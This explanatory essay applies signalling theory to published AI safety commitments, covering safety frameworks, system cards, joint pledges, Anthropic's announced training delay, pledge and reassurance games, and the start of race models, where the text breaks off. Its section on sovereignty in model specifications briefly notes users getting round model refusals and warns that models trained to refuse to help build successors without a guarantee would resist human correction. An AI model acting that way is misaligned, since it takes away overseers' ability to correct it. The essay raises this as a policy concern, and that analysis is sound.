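# Published AI Safety Commitments as Signals Between Rivals

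## What AI developers and states publish, and what makes a statement a signal

AI safety commitments are public statements by AI developers and governments about how they intend to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Companies have published many since 2023, including policies on when a model is too dangerous to release and reports on how they tested their models. Governments publish strategies, executive orders and joint declarations. Most of these texts are written for customers, regulators and the public, but competitors also read them for clues about how advanced the author's AI work is and whether the author will hold back when doing so would put it at a disadvantage. Economists and international relations scholars study such inferences in signalling theory. They disagree about how much a reader can learn this way, and whether published commitments ease or intensify competition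 over AI remains an open question.

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay announcing that the company would delay pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports him as saying that no particular incident lay behind the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The delay will continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on its successors.

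Amodei writes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial part of the usual gap. A manager at a rival company who reads the essay may conclude that Anthropic is serious about safety and that her own company could slow down too. She may also conclude that she has six weeks to overtake Anthropic. Since Amodei also asks in the essay for a law that would block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities, she may suspect that he wants to slow every company down.

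An official in Beijing would probably focus on a different sentence, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and his promise to slow down is part of an argument for keeping that lead.

Investors also reacted to the essay. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, closed 15.9% higher on the day it appeared. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported the rise alongside mounting criticism of Anthropic from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. Shareholders may have expected fewer accidents or less trouble with regulators, or they may have taken the delay as a hint that the next model is very powerful. One day's share price cannot settle which, but the rise matters to the other two readers. Amodei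 called the delays "costly", but if the market rewards a company for announcing a delay, the announcement costs less than it seems to, and a company with little interest in safety might make it too.

### The kinds of text

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities call for which safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had one. OpenAI calls its framework a preparedness framework, Anthropic a responsible scaling policy, and Google DeepMind a frontier safety framework. Much of the content consists of "if-then commitments" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), which require a company to respond in a certain way if a model reaches a certain level of capability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. Frameworks change often. Anthropic (2026)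 lists eight versions of its own between September 2023 and May 2026. One revision clarified a phrase about AI doubling the rate of progress that readers had found ambiguous. Anthropic explained that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, published with the model. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Cards go out of date quickly. By 19 November, according to Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released two new models. Risk reports are newer and broader. Anthropic introduced them in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, to quantify the risk from all its deployed models together. The same version introduced "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which list goals for the company's safety work. Developers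 also publish shorter policy statements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, covers the life of a model, from containment during research to safeguards against misuse after release.

Model specifications describe how a developer intends its AI to behave, though training does not always produce that behaviour. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* names the two best-known specifications, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's Constitution. Although specifications mostly concern the treatment of users, a foreign government could have reason to study them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models, as one sign that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries' survival.

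Companies make some promises jointly. In 2023 a group of them agreed with the White House to a list of measures. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turns the wording of that list into a checklist, which includes rewards for people who report weaknesses in a model and programmes to detect insider threats. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit of 2024, each signatory promised to set out the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately mitigated. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), all the frontier AI companies, those that build the most capable models, have adopted these commitments. In the latest joint pledge, made in 2026, Anthropic and several other leading developers promised President Trump that they would police their own models.

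States make their positions public through executive orders, strategies, treaties and votes in international bodies. In *Costly signaling* (2023), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Owen Daniels examined the Biden administration's executive order on AI as a signal and stressed how much governments gain from signalling clearly. Commitments that predate concern about AI also count. Patell and Guest point out that the United States pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China.

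System cards and risk reports mostly describe what a company has already found or done, while frameworks and pledges describe what it will do. A reader with enough access could check a report on the day it appears, but nobody can check whether a company keeps a promise until the time comes to keep it.

### Signals, senders and types

A signal is a statement or action by one party, the sender, from which another party, the receiver, can learn something that the sender knows and the receiver does not. The hidden trait that the receiver wants to know is called the sender's type. The types here are careful and careless developers, or restrained and aggressive states.

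Companies have a practical reason to care about one another's type. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes a coordination problem in which a company's safety measures protect the world less if other companies do not adopt comparable ones. For example, holding back a dangerous capability does little good if a careless rival releases the same capability a month later.

Careless developers also want to look careful. Cheap talk is a statement that an actor can make and then break without losing anything. In *International Security*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo summarizes the standard objection to it, which is that actors with good and bad intentions could equally well take an action that requires no sacrifice, so observers learn nothing credible about their plans from it. A signal is called pooling when every type of actor sends it and separating when only one type does.

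Most real promises fall between those that every developer would publish and those that only careful developers would. Suppose a rival thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If both types would publish a certain promise, reading it should leave the rival's estimate that the developer is careful at 50%. If every careful developer would publish it but only one in four careless developers would, the estimate should rise to 80%, because four in five of the developers who publish it are careful. If no careless developer would publish it, the rival can be sure the developer is careful. The wording is the same in all three cases, and the estimate changes only with the share of careless developers who would publish it.

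A rival now learns very little from the fact that a company has a safety framework, because all the frontier companies have promised to have one and laws in the European Union and California increasingly require it. To learn more, the rival has to look at what the framework contains or what the company does afterwards.

A costly signal is a statement or action by which the sender gives something up, either at once or if it breaks its word. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of companies' environmental claims, notes that any firm can publish a net-zero pledge, but shutting down a coal boiler takes more than a public statement. The study traces the idea to the economist Michael Spence, who developed it in 1973 for the labour market. For the signal to work, a careful sender must be willing to accept that loss and a careless one must not, a condition that formal models make precise.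 *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) approaches the same problem through "fakeability", which is how hard it is to send the signal without doing the thing it stands for.

That paper adds that the same signal can mean different things in different contexts. Amodei's essay is an example. A few weeks before it appeared, METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A reader who knows this may find a six-week delay small compared with that pace.

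A sender's type can also change, although the usual models treat it as fixed. Patell and Guest object that governments change their personnel and people change their aims, especially when great power comes within reach. A receiver who correctly judges that a sender is restrained today therefore can't be sure it will still be restrained in three years. A company may also change when it acquires new shareholders or a new chief executive.

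### Four ways to pay for a signal

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner brought this theory to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report for CSET. They used four mechanisms from the study of international relations. The political scientist James Fearon had described two of them, tying hands and sinking costs, in 1997. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that these two differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these distinctions gives four mechanisms, and Quek called the other two installment costs and reducible costs.

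| Mechanism | When the cost falls | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test every model before release |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building a large test facility |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Keeping running accounts of how a data centre uses its AI chips |
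| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender recovers some of the cost if it keeps its word | Paying early for models whose workings people can inspect |

Most published commitments work by tying the sender's hands. They bind through audience costs, the penalties that voters, customers, staff or other states impose on someone who breaks a public promise. These audiences have to notice the breach, which is easier when the promise is worded exactly. Anthropic's first framework set an interval of three months between rounds of evaluation. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished its latest round three days late, which it could hardly have done if the policy had only promised to test "regularly". In the same update it lengthened the interval to six months. The episode was trivial for safety, but it shows that tying hands is weaker when the sender writes the promise, because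 the sender can usually also loosen it.

A sunk cost cannot be recovered, whatever happens next. A developer that builds a test facility, for example, can still ignore the results. A rival can learn only that the developer cared enough about testing, or about appearing to care, to spend the money.

Installment costs look similar but continue into the future, which makes them less certain. Quek separates costs that the sender cannot escape from costs that it could stop incurring. Rewards for finding flaws in a model, like those the companies promised the White House, belong to the second group because a company can close the programme when budgets tighten. Such a signal may need a hand-tying commitment to support it, such as a public promise that makes closing the programme embarrassing.

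Reducible costs are the least familiar kind. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis. The shelters are expensive, but they would lower the cost of a war, so the threat to fight becomes more believable. CSET's AI example is investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine. A developer that then checks its models carefully recovers part of the investment because the checks become cheaper, while one that releases models unchecked recovers much less. Patell and Guest describe a purer version, in which a state places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment. They concede that present policy contains little like this.

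CSET's definition of a costly signal is narrower than its list. The definition refers to a penalty for backing down or failing to make good. This fits tied hands but leaves out sunk and installment costs, which the sender bears even if it keeps its word. Fearon and Quek worked mainly with threats, where the sender wants to show that it will fight. Safety commitments, by contrast, are meant to reassure the other side that the sender will not exploit or endanger it. Patell and Guest therefore had to reverse the mechanisms, so that the sender is penalized for aggression instead of for backing down.

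In practice, signals usually combine several mechanisms. Quek observes that a government announcing a military base commits itself to a future cost, which becomes a sunk cost only during construction. Anthropic's delay works the same way. On the day the essay was published, most of the six weeks still lay ahead, and the company could have cut them short. But starting before the January date it had announced would now be embarrassing, so the announcement tied its hands a little. Each week that passes without training then becomes a sunk cost, because the company can't recover the time. Anthropic is also using the delay to build computing systems that protect its models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model works, from theft. A rival can infer less from this spending than from the lost weeks, because even a careless company would want to guard its most valuable property.

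### Safety and capability in the same document

Signals of safety show that the sender is careful, while signals of capability show what it can do. Developers rarely publish one kind without the other, and the two can have opposite effects on a rival. The rival may feel able to slow down if it learns that a competitor is careful, but may hurry if it learns that the competitor is strong.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 begins with gains in coding, computer use and scientific reasoning, and says that the model matches or exceeds two of the company's other strong models on many evaluations. The safety findings follow. Anthropic judged that the model could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones, and it kept the expanded biological safeguards of earlier models. It also judged that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm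 from misalignment, meaning an AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Several findings belong to both categories. Anthropic reports that its internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of development. This reassures regulators that the company remains below a danger line in its framework. It is also competitive intelligence for OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory, because it puts an upper bound on how much Anthropic's own models are speeding up Anthropic's work. The overlap is hard to avoid because a framework that ties safeguards to capabilities requires the company to measure those capabilities, and rivals can read the results it publishes as evidence of care.

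Anthropic also admits weaknesses in the card. In one set of tests, run without the extra safeguards the company applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A company that only wanted to look good would have been tempted to omit this result, so a rival has some reason to trust the more flattering results in the card. That reason is limited, because a company might admit a small fault to make a large claim believable.

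Withholding a model can signal both caution and capability more strongly than releasing it. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. Anthropic had concluded that the model's skill at cyberattack made broad release irresponsible, and gave selected partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. Forgoing a general release costs money, which supports a developer's claim to be careful. But the developer cannot explain that decision without also announcing that it has built a formidable model.

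OpenAI's system cards also combine capability claims with safety information. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, introduces a "new frontier agentic coding model" that can work coherently over millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, and turns to safety measures in the next paragraph. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* argues that a sender chooses not only whether to reveal or conceal a capability, but also how to reveal it and through which channel. It also warns that senders emit some signals unintentionally.

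### True, believed, acted upon

Whether a safety commitment is true, whether rivals believe it, and whether they act on it are separate questions that are easy to confuse. For Anthropic's delay, the first question is whether pretraining waits until January and whether the company uses the time as it said it would. The second is what people at OpenAI, at Google DeepMind or in Beijing expect Anthropic to do. Answering the third would require looking at the rivals' own training schedules and safety budgets.

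What a developer or state promises, what it does, and what its rivals believe each require different evidence. The text of a commitment shows only what was promised. Stelling and colleagues, who graded the frameworks, list as a limitation of their study that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice. Outsiders often have little besides the text to go on. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that develop the models. Rivals' beliefs are even harder to observe, since companies and governments seldom publish whether they think a competitor is sincere. The jump in Anthropic's share price reflects investors' reactions, so it is not evidence of what rivals believe.

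Whether a commitment is true, whether a rival believes it, and whether the rival acts on it are separate questions. A rival may disbelieve a true promise because a liar would have made the same one. It may copy a commitment it does not believe because customers or regulators have come to expect one from every developer. And a rival that fully believes Amodei's essay could still decide to train through December.

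## Signalling models and when a safety promise should be believed

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, determines how much a safety commitment should change a rival's mind. The rival starts with some odds that the developer is careful. When the developer publishes a commitment, the rival multiplies those odds by the share of careful developers who would publish it, divided by the share of careless developers who would.

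Suppose the rival initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 95% of careful developers and 85% of careless ones would publish a safety framework. Careful developers are then only about 1.12 times as likely to publish one, so publication raises the rival's estimate that the developer is careful from 50% to about 53%. If just 20% of careless developers would publish one, careful developers are 4.75 times as likely to do so, and the estimate rises to about 83%. These percentages are hypothetical, and a real rival would have to guess the publication rates from what it knows about the industry.

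A missing framework can be more informative than a published one. In the first case, 5% of careful developers and 15% of careless ones would publish nothing, so the rival's estimate of the chance that a developer without a framework is careful should fall to 25%. Careless developers therefore have a good reason to publish even when they get little credit for it, because they avoid suspicion.

The rival's conclusion also depends on what it believed beforehand. If it had thought there was a 10% chance that the developer was careful, even the stronger signal would raise its estimate to only about 35%. A competitor in California and a ministry in Beijing could agree completely about which kinds of company publish frameworks and still disagree about whether a particular company is careful.

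Publishing more documents helps less than one might expect. Matching the stronger signal would take about fourteen independent signals as weak as the first. A company's framework, roadmap and system cards are not independent, because a careless company that has hired people to write one can have them write the others.

The ratio can be much above one only if careless developers have some reason not to publish. That reason is usually cost, but free statements can sometimes be informative too. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites a 2007 model by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which free statements about several issues carry information even when free statements about a single issue could not. A developer that can only say how much it cares about safety will always say "a great deal". If it has to say whether it worries more about biological weapons or cyberattacks, exaggerating one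 worry means playing down the other, so it may as well tell the truth. A rival can learn the developer's priorities this way, but not whether the developer will spend anything on them.

### A pledge worked through in numbers

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to make a public safety pledge, with illustrative payoffs in arbitrary units. A pledge brings goodwill worth 10 from customers, staff and regulators. Cutting corners on safety is worth 30 to a careless developer and 2 to a careful one, with or without a pledge. A developer caught breaking its pledge loses 40.

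| Developer | Gain from cutting corners | Chance of detection | No pledge | Pledge and keep it | Pledge and break it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 30 | 10% | 30 | 10 | 36 | Pledge and break it |
| Careful | 2 | 10% | 2 | 10 | 8 | Pledge and keep it |
| Careless | 30 | 50% | 30 | 10 | 20 | No pledge |
| Careful | 2 | 50% | 2 | 10 | −8 | Pledge and keep it |
| Less tempted careless | 8 | 50% | 8 | 10 | −2 | Pledge and keep it |

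If the chance of detection is 10%, a careless developer expects to lose only 4 by cheating, so it pledges and cheats. A careful developer makes the same pledge and complies, so a rival can't tell from the pledge which type it faces.

At 50%, the expected penalty is 20. The careless developer would now get only 20 by pledging and cheating, less than the 30 it would get by not pledging, so it doesn't pledge, and the pledge separates the two types.

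In the last row, the careless developer has less to gain from cutting corners, perhaps because customers have stopped paying a premium for the newest model. Both it and the careful developer make the pledge and keep it, so rivals still can't use the pledge to tell them apart. But the pledge does change conduct, because without it the careless developer would have cut corners. A rival that only wants to know whether the tests will take place can therefore rely on the pledge, as long as neither the penalty nor the chance of detection falls. If either does, the careless developer will start cheating again.

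A careless developer chooses between a false pledge and silence by comparing the goodwill with the expected penalty, since it collects the temptation of 30 either way. It prefers silence only when the chance of detection exceeds 25%. If the public becomes more grateful for pledges, inspectors have to catch violations more often to keep pledges informative. For example, if goodwill rose from 10 to 25, the chance of detection would have to exceed 62.5% before careless developers stopped making false pledges. If the chance of detection fell below 5%, even the careful developer would break its word, because it is less tempted than the careless one but still has 2 to gain.

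Goodwill would probably not stay at 10 if everyone knew that careless developers were pledging too. Suppose it equals 10 times the probability observers assign to the developer being careful, that they start with even odds, and that the chance of detection is 20%. If no careless developer pledged, each would be tempted to, because a false pledge would bring 32, compared with 30 for not pledging. If they all pledged, goodwill would fall to 5 and a false pledge would bring only 27. In equilibrium, one careless developer in four makes a false pledge. Observers then put the chance that a pledging developer is careful at 80%, and careless developers do equally well whether they pledge or not.

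In practice, the penalty and the chance of detection depend largely on laws and outside inspectors. The signalling game also covers only what the rival believes. Predicting whether a rival that believes a pledge will slow down or speed up requires a model of the race itself.

### Bluffing in models of military threats

International relations scholars worked out much of this theory for threats. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces it to the security commitments the United States took on around the world after 1945. The country needed other governments to believe it would go to war for distant allies. In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that a state could make such commitments more credible by tying its hands.

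*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) compares tying hands with sinking costs in a formal game. Leaders in the game never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning they never send one and then fail to act when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged the puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

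One possible answer is that real audience costs are often too small. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) limits how large a penalty a defending state can create for backing down, and its outcomes are close to the three in the pledge game. A large penalty can separate resolute states from irresolute ones, because a state that would back down no longer dares to make the threat. It can also make a state that would otherwise have backed down prefer fighting to retreating, so the threat is credible even though making it reveals nothing about the state's resolve. If the state can create only a small penalty, irresolute states bluff.

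A larger penalty is needed to prevent bluffing when more challengers can be deterred. In one numerical example, the prize is worth 0.8 to an irresolute defender, and the largest penalty the defender can create is 0.6. If 40% of possible challengers would leave alone a defender they knew would fight, a penalty of about 0.53 is enough to prevent bluffing. If two-thirds would, bluffing succeeds more often, and the required penalty rises to 1.02, which is more than the defender can create. Similarly, a developer would be more tempted to make a false promise to be careful if its competitors readily slowed down in response.

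Sawada and colleagues also propose a way to signal without large penalties. Before a state knows how much it will care about a future dispute, it commits to a rule about which costly action it will take in each case. The penalty can then be very small, because the action gets its meaning from the rule. If the state is likely to be resolute, the best rule reverses the usual meaning, so the state takes a costly action when it is irresolute and does nothing when it is resolute. The United States already has some of what this scheme requires in its military alert levels. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Russians would immediately notice a lower state of readiness.

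A developer could try something similar by committing to announce every missed test, so that silence would imply it had missed none. But a careless developer would still benefit from staying silent after missing one, which is why Sawada and colleagues look to laws and automated systems to make a state follow its rule.

### When the prize is overwhelming power

Safety commitments are meant to reassure, and threats also depend on reassurance. RUSI, a British defence think tank, cites Schelling's observation that a threat to shoot someone who takes one more step works only if that person believes stopping will keep them safe.

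Patell and Guest invert Fearon's game to model reassurance. In their version, the United States expects to obtain very powerful AI before anyone else and wants to convince a rival state that it will not use the AI to threaten that state's survival. The rival fears that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way in every dimension of power and keep that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will necessarily make such an advantage possible, but they worry that a frightened rival might start a war to prevent it.

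The game has three steps. First, the United States learns privately whether it is restrained or aggressive and chooses a signal. The rival then sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which would harm both sides. If there is no war, the United States obtains the decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival. Only an aggressive United States gains from using it, and its use harms the rival more than a war would have.

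The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Patell and Guest. Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war. If an aggressive United States used its advantage, it would gain 100 and the rival would lose 80.

Suppose the United States tries to show restraint by spending money up front. A restrained United States would pay at most 20 to prevent a war that would cost it 20. An aggressive one would pay up to 120, because peace would save it the 20 and let it collect 100 later. Any sum large enough to deter the aggressive type would also deter the restrained type. The spending therefore fails as a signal, because ordinary costly signals rely on the honest sender being willing to pay more than the impostor.

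Installment costs fail for the same reason. The United States would owe them whether it kept its word or not, so an aggressive government would accept them to reach the final step safely. The mathematics seems sound, but it depends on war being equally bad for both types. A restrained government that dreaded war much more than an aggressive one, by more than 100 in the example, could pay a sum that the other would refuse. Real observers may also be easier to convince than the rival in the game, since expensive sunk-cost signals did raise credibility in Quek's experiments.

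Tying hands works better, even though it doesn't reveal the sender's type. Suppose the United States makes a public promise and incurs a penalty only if it breaks it. An aggressive government will make the same promise as a restrained one, because at worst it has to keep its word and gains nothing, which is better than losing 20 in a war. But if the penalty is at least 100, the aggressive government has no reason to break the promise. The less tempted developer in the pledge game kept its word for the same reason. A rival that understands this can leave the United States in peace without knowing which type it is facing.

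Reducible costs, such as assets held in escrow, lead to the same condition in Patell and Guest's analysis. If the United States would forfeit at least as much as it could gain from aggression, both types refrain from it.

A promise does separate the types in one case, when an aggressive government is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival would catch up, that it prefers to fight at once. With the numbers above, it would have to lose at least 20 by leaving the advantage unused, and the penalty would have to be at least 120. This is of little help to the rival, which identifies the aggressive government by going to war with it.

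### What changes between the promise and the test

It is hard to arrange a penalty for breaking a promise that is as large as the prize, because the balance of power may change before the promise has to be kept. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. Audience costs work abroad because other states can later punish a government that breaks its word, but a government with a decisive advantage might no longer need allies, trading partners or anyone else's good opinion. At home, voters may not want to punish their leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefits from the breach.

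Money has the same weakness, because a sum that would hurt the United States today could be trivial after powerful AI had made its economy many times larger. Patell and Guest think reputation would count for something, since a government may prefer running a rich, admired country to ruling a world that hates it. But they consider this too weak to make a promise credible on its own.

The type-shift problem is that the government's personnel or aims may change before the promise is tested. Patell and Guest add to their model a probability that a restrained government will turn aggressive before the last step. The rival should then refrain from war only if this probability is no higher than the cost of war divided by the loss from being attacked later. With the numbers used here, the threshold is 20 divided by 80, or 25%.

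But the formula assumes that a new government could gain more from aggression than the penalty was designed to offset. If the penalty is already large enough to restrain an aggressive government, the promise holds even if a restrained government becomes aggressive. A penalty of 100 would still bind a later government that stood to gain 90 from aggression, but not one that stood to gain 150. The problems of changing intentions and shifting power are therefore connected. A country can protect itself against changes in its own intentions by setting the penalty higher than its present temptations require, but power may shift so far that no feasible penalty is high enough.

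In the formal games, the rival knows that the United States will get its decisive advantage. A real government would be unsure of three things: whether such an advantage is possible at all, whether the United States is on course to get it, and whether the United States would use it against that particular country. If the rival puts these probabilities at 50%, 40% and 50%, and they are independent, the chance of the outcome it fears is 10%, well below the 25% at which war becomes worthwhile. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is much easier in such conditions, because the United States only needs to keep the rival's estimate below the level at which it would attack, rather than prove that it is restrained.

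The reassurance also does not have to be permanent. If the rival expects to catch up in AI or find another source of strength, it needs to trust the United States only until then.

The same uncertainty can make a reassuring gesture backfire. New safeguards for AI-designed weapons suggest that such weapons are on the way. Suppose that an announcement persuades the rival to lower the last of its three probabilities from 50% to 40%, but also to raise the second, the chance that the United States is on course, from 40% to 60%. The overall risk rises from 10% to 12%, even though the rival now thinks better of American intentions. Patell and Guest recognize this danger but expect the benefits to outweigh it, because such an announcement is fairly weak evidence of a decisive advantage. Whether they are right depends on how closely the rival is already watching American AI. If its intelligence services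 know about the weapons, the announcement can hardly alarm them further.

### Sovereignty in model specifications

Patell and Guest propose writing respect for sovereignty into American model specifications and having developers train the models to act accordingly, for instance by rewarding answers that comply. In the modest version of the proposal, the text mainly signals that the United States still values sovereignty, and it could have some value even if officials could get around it. In the ambitious version, every American AI system would refuse to help destroy another state, so the government could not use AI to do so even if it wanted to. Patell and Guest call a measure that removes an option like this a foreclosure guarantee.

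The modest version is a weak signal. Adding a sentence to a specification takes almost no effort, and an aggressive government would be as happy to see it there as a restrained one, so by Bayes' rule it should do little to change a rival's beliefs. The sentence starts to constrain the government only when removing it is difficult or embarrassing. Patell and Guest would therefore add rules for how the government uses AI, including a public process for changing a specification, audits whenever someone removes a guarantee, and strict limits on who may use a model without one. They expect these rules to impose only small burdens, far too small to hold back a government pursuing a world-changing prize.

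They also note that spending on research to make models follow their specifications is weak evidence of restraint. Developers and governments want obedient models anyway, so an aggressive government would fund the same work.

The ambitious version would be far more convincing if it worked, but developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and users keep finding ways to obtain forbidden answers. A rival would also have to verify that the models it knows about respect sovereignty and that no secret models violate it. Even a genuine guarantee might not last, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away.

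The third difficulty is that a model could respect sovereignty perfectly and still contribute to ordinary research that leads to a devastating weapon. Soldiers could then use the weapon without asking the model. To prevent this, the model would have to refuse to help with much useful science.

Finally, AI systems help build their successors, so a lasting guarantee would require each model to refuse to help create a successor that lacks it. Patell and Guest warn that this would make it harder for people to correct an AI whose aims turned out wrong, and that the same technique could fix bad principles in place as firmly as good ones.

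Their other proposals face similar trade-offs between feasibility and force. Congress could demand a say before the United States strikes first, which would make a secret change of policy harder. But the wording of such a law could leave gaps. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. An attack by automated weapons that lasted an afternoon might fall outside that definition.

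The United States could also keep large numbers of its AI chips in a country it does not control, and use them remotely. If it attacked the rival, the host country could seize or destroy them. This would avoid the question of when to return the deposit, because the United States could use the chips all along. But an aggressive government might try to take them back by force, and no one knows how many chips would be enough. A more speculative idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The rival would need proof that the lock was genuine, that the United States had no large unlocked arsenal, and that nobody could fool the sensors into falsely detecting an attack. Patell and Guest present both measures as speculative, and think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like them today.

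Diplomacy is much less demanding, and Patell and Guest find several uses for it despite its reputation as cheap talk. Regular meetings let each side renew its assurances as officials change, which helps with type shift. They also give the United States some idea of whether the rival believes its assurances while there is still time to try a stronger signal.

### Looking beyond promises

In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Sarita Rosenstock of the University of Melbourne questions whether credible promises are the right thing to look for. Every developer would like the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of honouring it, so anyone who relies on commitments must keep devising penalties to stop developers from cheating. She suggests studying all of a developer's visible behaviour, including what it leaves unsaid.

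She is also sceptical about inferring intentions. The people who draft a company's ethical principles may be sincere, but the principles may still be useless for predicting what the company will do when safety becomes expensive. A rival therefore gains less from knowing whether the drafters are sincere than from knowing whether anything inside the company or its market would make it act as they intended.

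Her first test for a signal is fakeability, or how easily an impostor could send it. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high into the air, which a slow gazelle cannot easily imitate. Poisonous frogs advertise their poison with bright colours, but some harmless frogs have evolved the same colours. A promise to test every model is closer to the frogs' colours, since a developer can make it without intending to run the tests. Detailed results that outsiders can reproduce are more like the gazelle's leap, because a developer that skipped the tests would have trouble inventing results that matched what outsiders found.

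Rosenstock regards a signal's cost and how hard it is to fake as two views of the same thing. In a model she built with Cailin O'Connor, players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or exploit each other, and a player who has exploited someone can apologize. Apologies help cooperation spread if they are either costly or hard to fake. This result holds only if the same players keep meeting and some of them risk accepting an apology before they can be sure it is sincere. Competing AI companies probably meet the first condition, because they will deal with one another for years. A state that expected to escape all later retaliation would not, so Rosenstock's optimism about apologies does not automatically apply to Patell and Guest's problem.

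The second test is context. If a shop sells a five-kilogram sack of rice that weighs two kilograms, the buyer stops trusting the shop but still trusts the kilogram as a unit. A seller has more room to cheat with a vague unit such as a bushel, because buyers cannot easily tell when it has shrunk. Many phrases in safety documents, such as "appropriate safeguards", are similarly vague. A company can also mislead without saying anything false, by reporting a good score on one measure and leaving out a poor score on a related one. Readers tend to assume that a report contains what they need to know. They may be even less suspicious when the same claims reach them through a university or a government body, although the company still has a commercial interest in them.

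The third test is whether a signal's meaning has drifted. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. British officials in colonial India reportedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. Safety frameworks may have drifted in the same way without anyone acting in bad faith. If only 20% of careless developers would have published a framework when the practice was new, but 85% would do so once customers and regulators expected it, a framework that once justified 83% confidence that its developer was careful would now justify about 53%.

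Rosenstock would look for signs of general trustworthiness rather than check promises one at a time. She borrows a definition from the philosopher Karen Jones, who considers someone trustworthy in a particular matter if they are competent in it and treat others' reliance on them as a compelling reason to act. A rival can find evidence of competence in a developer's past tests and incidents, and can see whether the developer acknowledges that others depend on it. It is much harder to see from outside whether that dependence influences the developer's decisions, and Rosenstock offers no method for measuring this in a company.

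Her paper is conceptual and contains no data on how AI companies behave, so it cannot show that visible conduct predicts future restraint better than promises do. Signs of trustworthiness can also become less reliable once rivals start to reward them. She cites research suggesting that communities find the truth more reliably when they try several methods rather than settling quickly on one. This is a reason to compare a competitor's promises with its test results, treatment of outside examiners and response to past mistakes. A careless company can prepare for a single well-known measure, but would find it harder to look careful on all of these for years.

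## Race models and how rivals respond to disclosure

A rival may believe a safety commitment and still respond by developing faster. Economists study such responses with models of a race, in which each developer divides its effort between speed and safety, and a disaster caused by one developer harms them all. Rivals can learn from a developer's publications how capable it is, how fast it plans to go and what dangers it has found. Each kind of information gives them different reasons to speed up or slow down.

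*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models the trade-off between safety and speed. Each team starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its performance equals its capability minus its safety. The team with the best performance builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 minus that team's safety. Any team can improve its chances of winning by cutting safety, and the others then have a reason to cut theirs.

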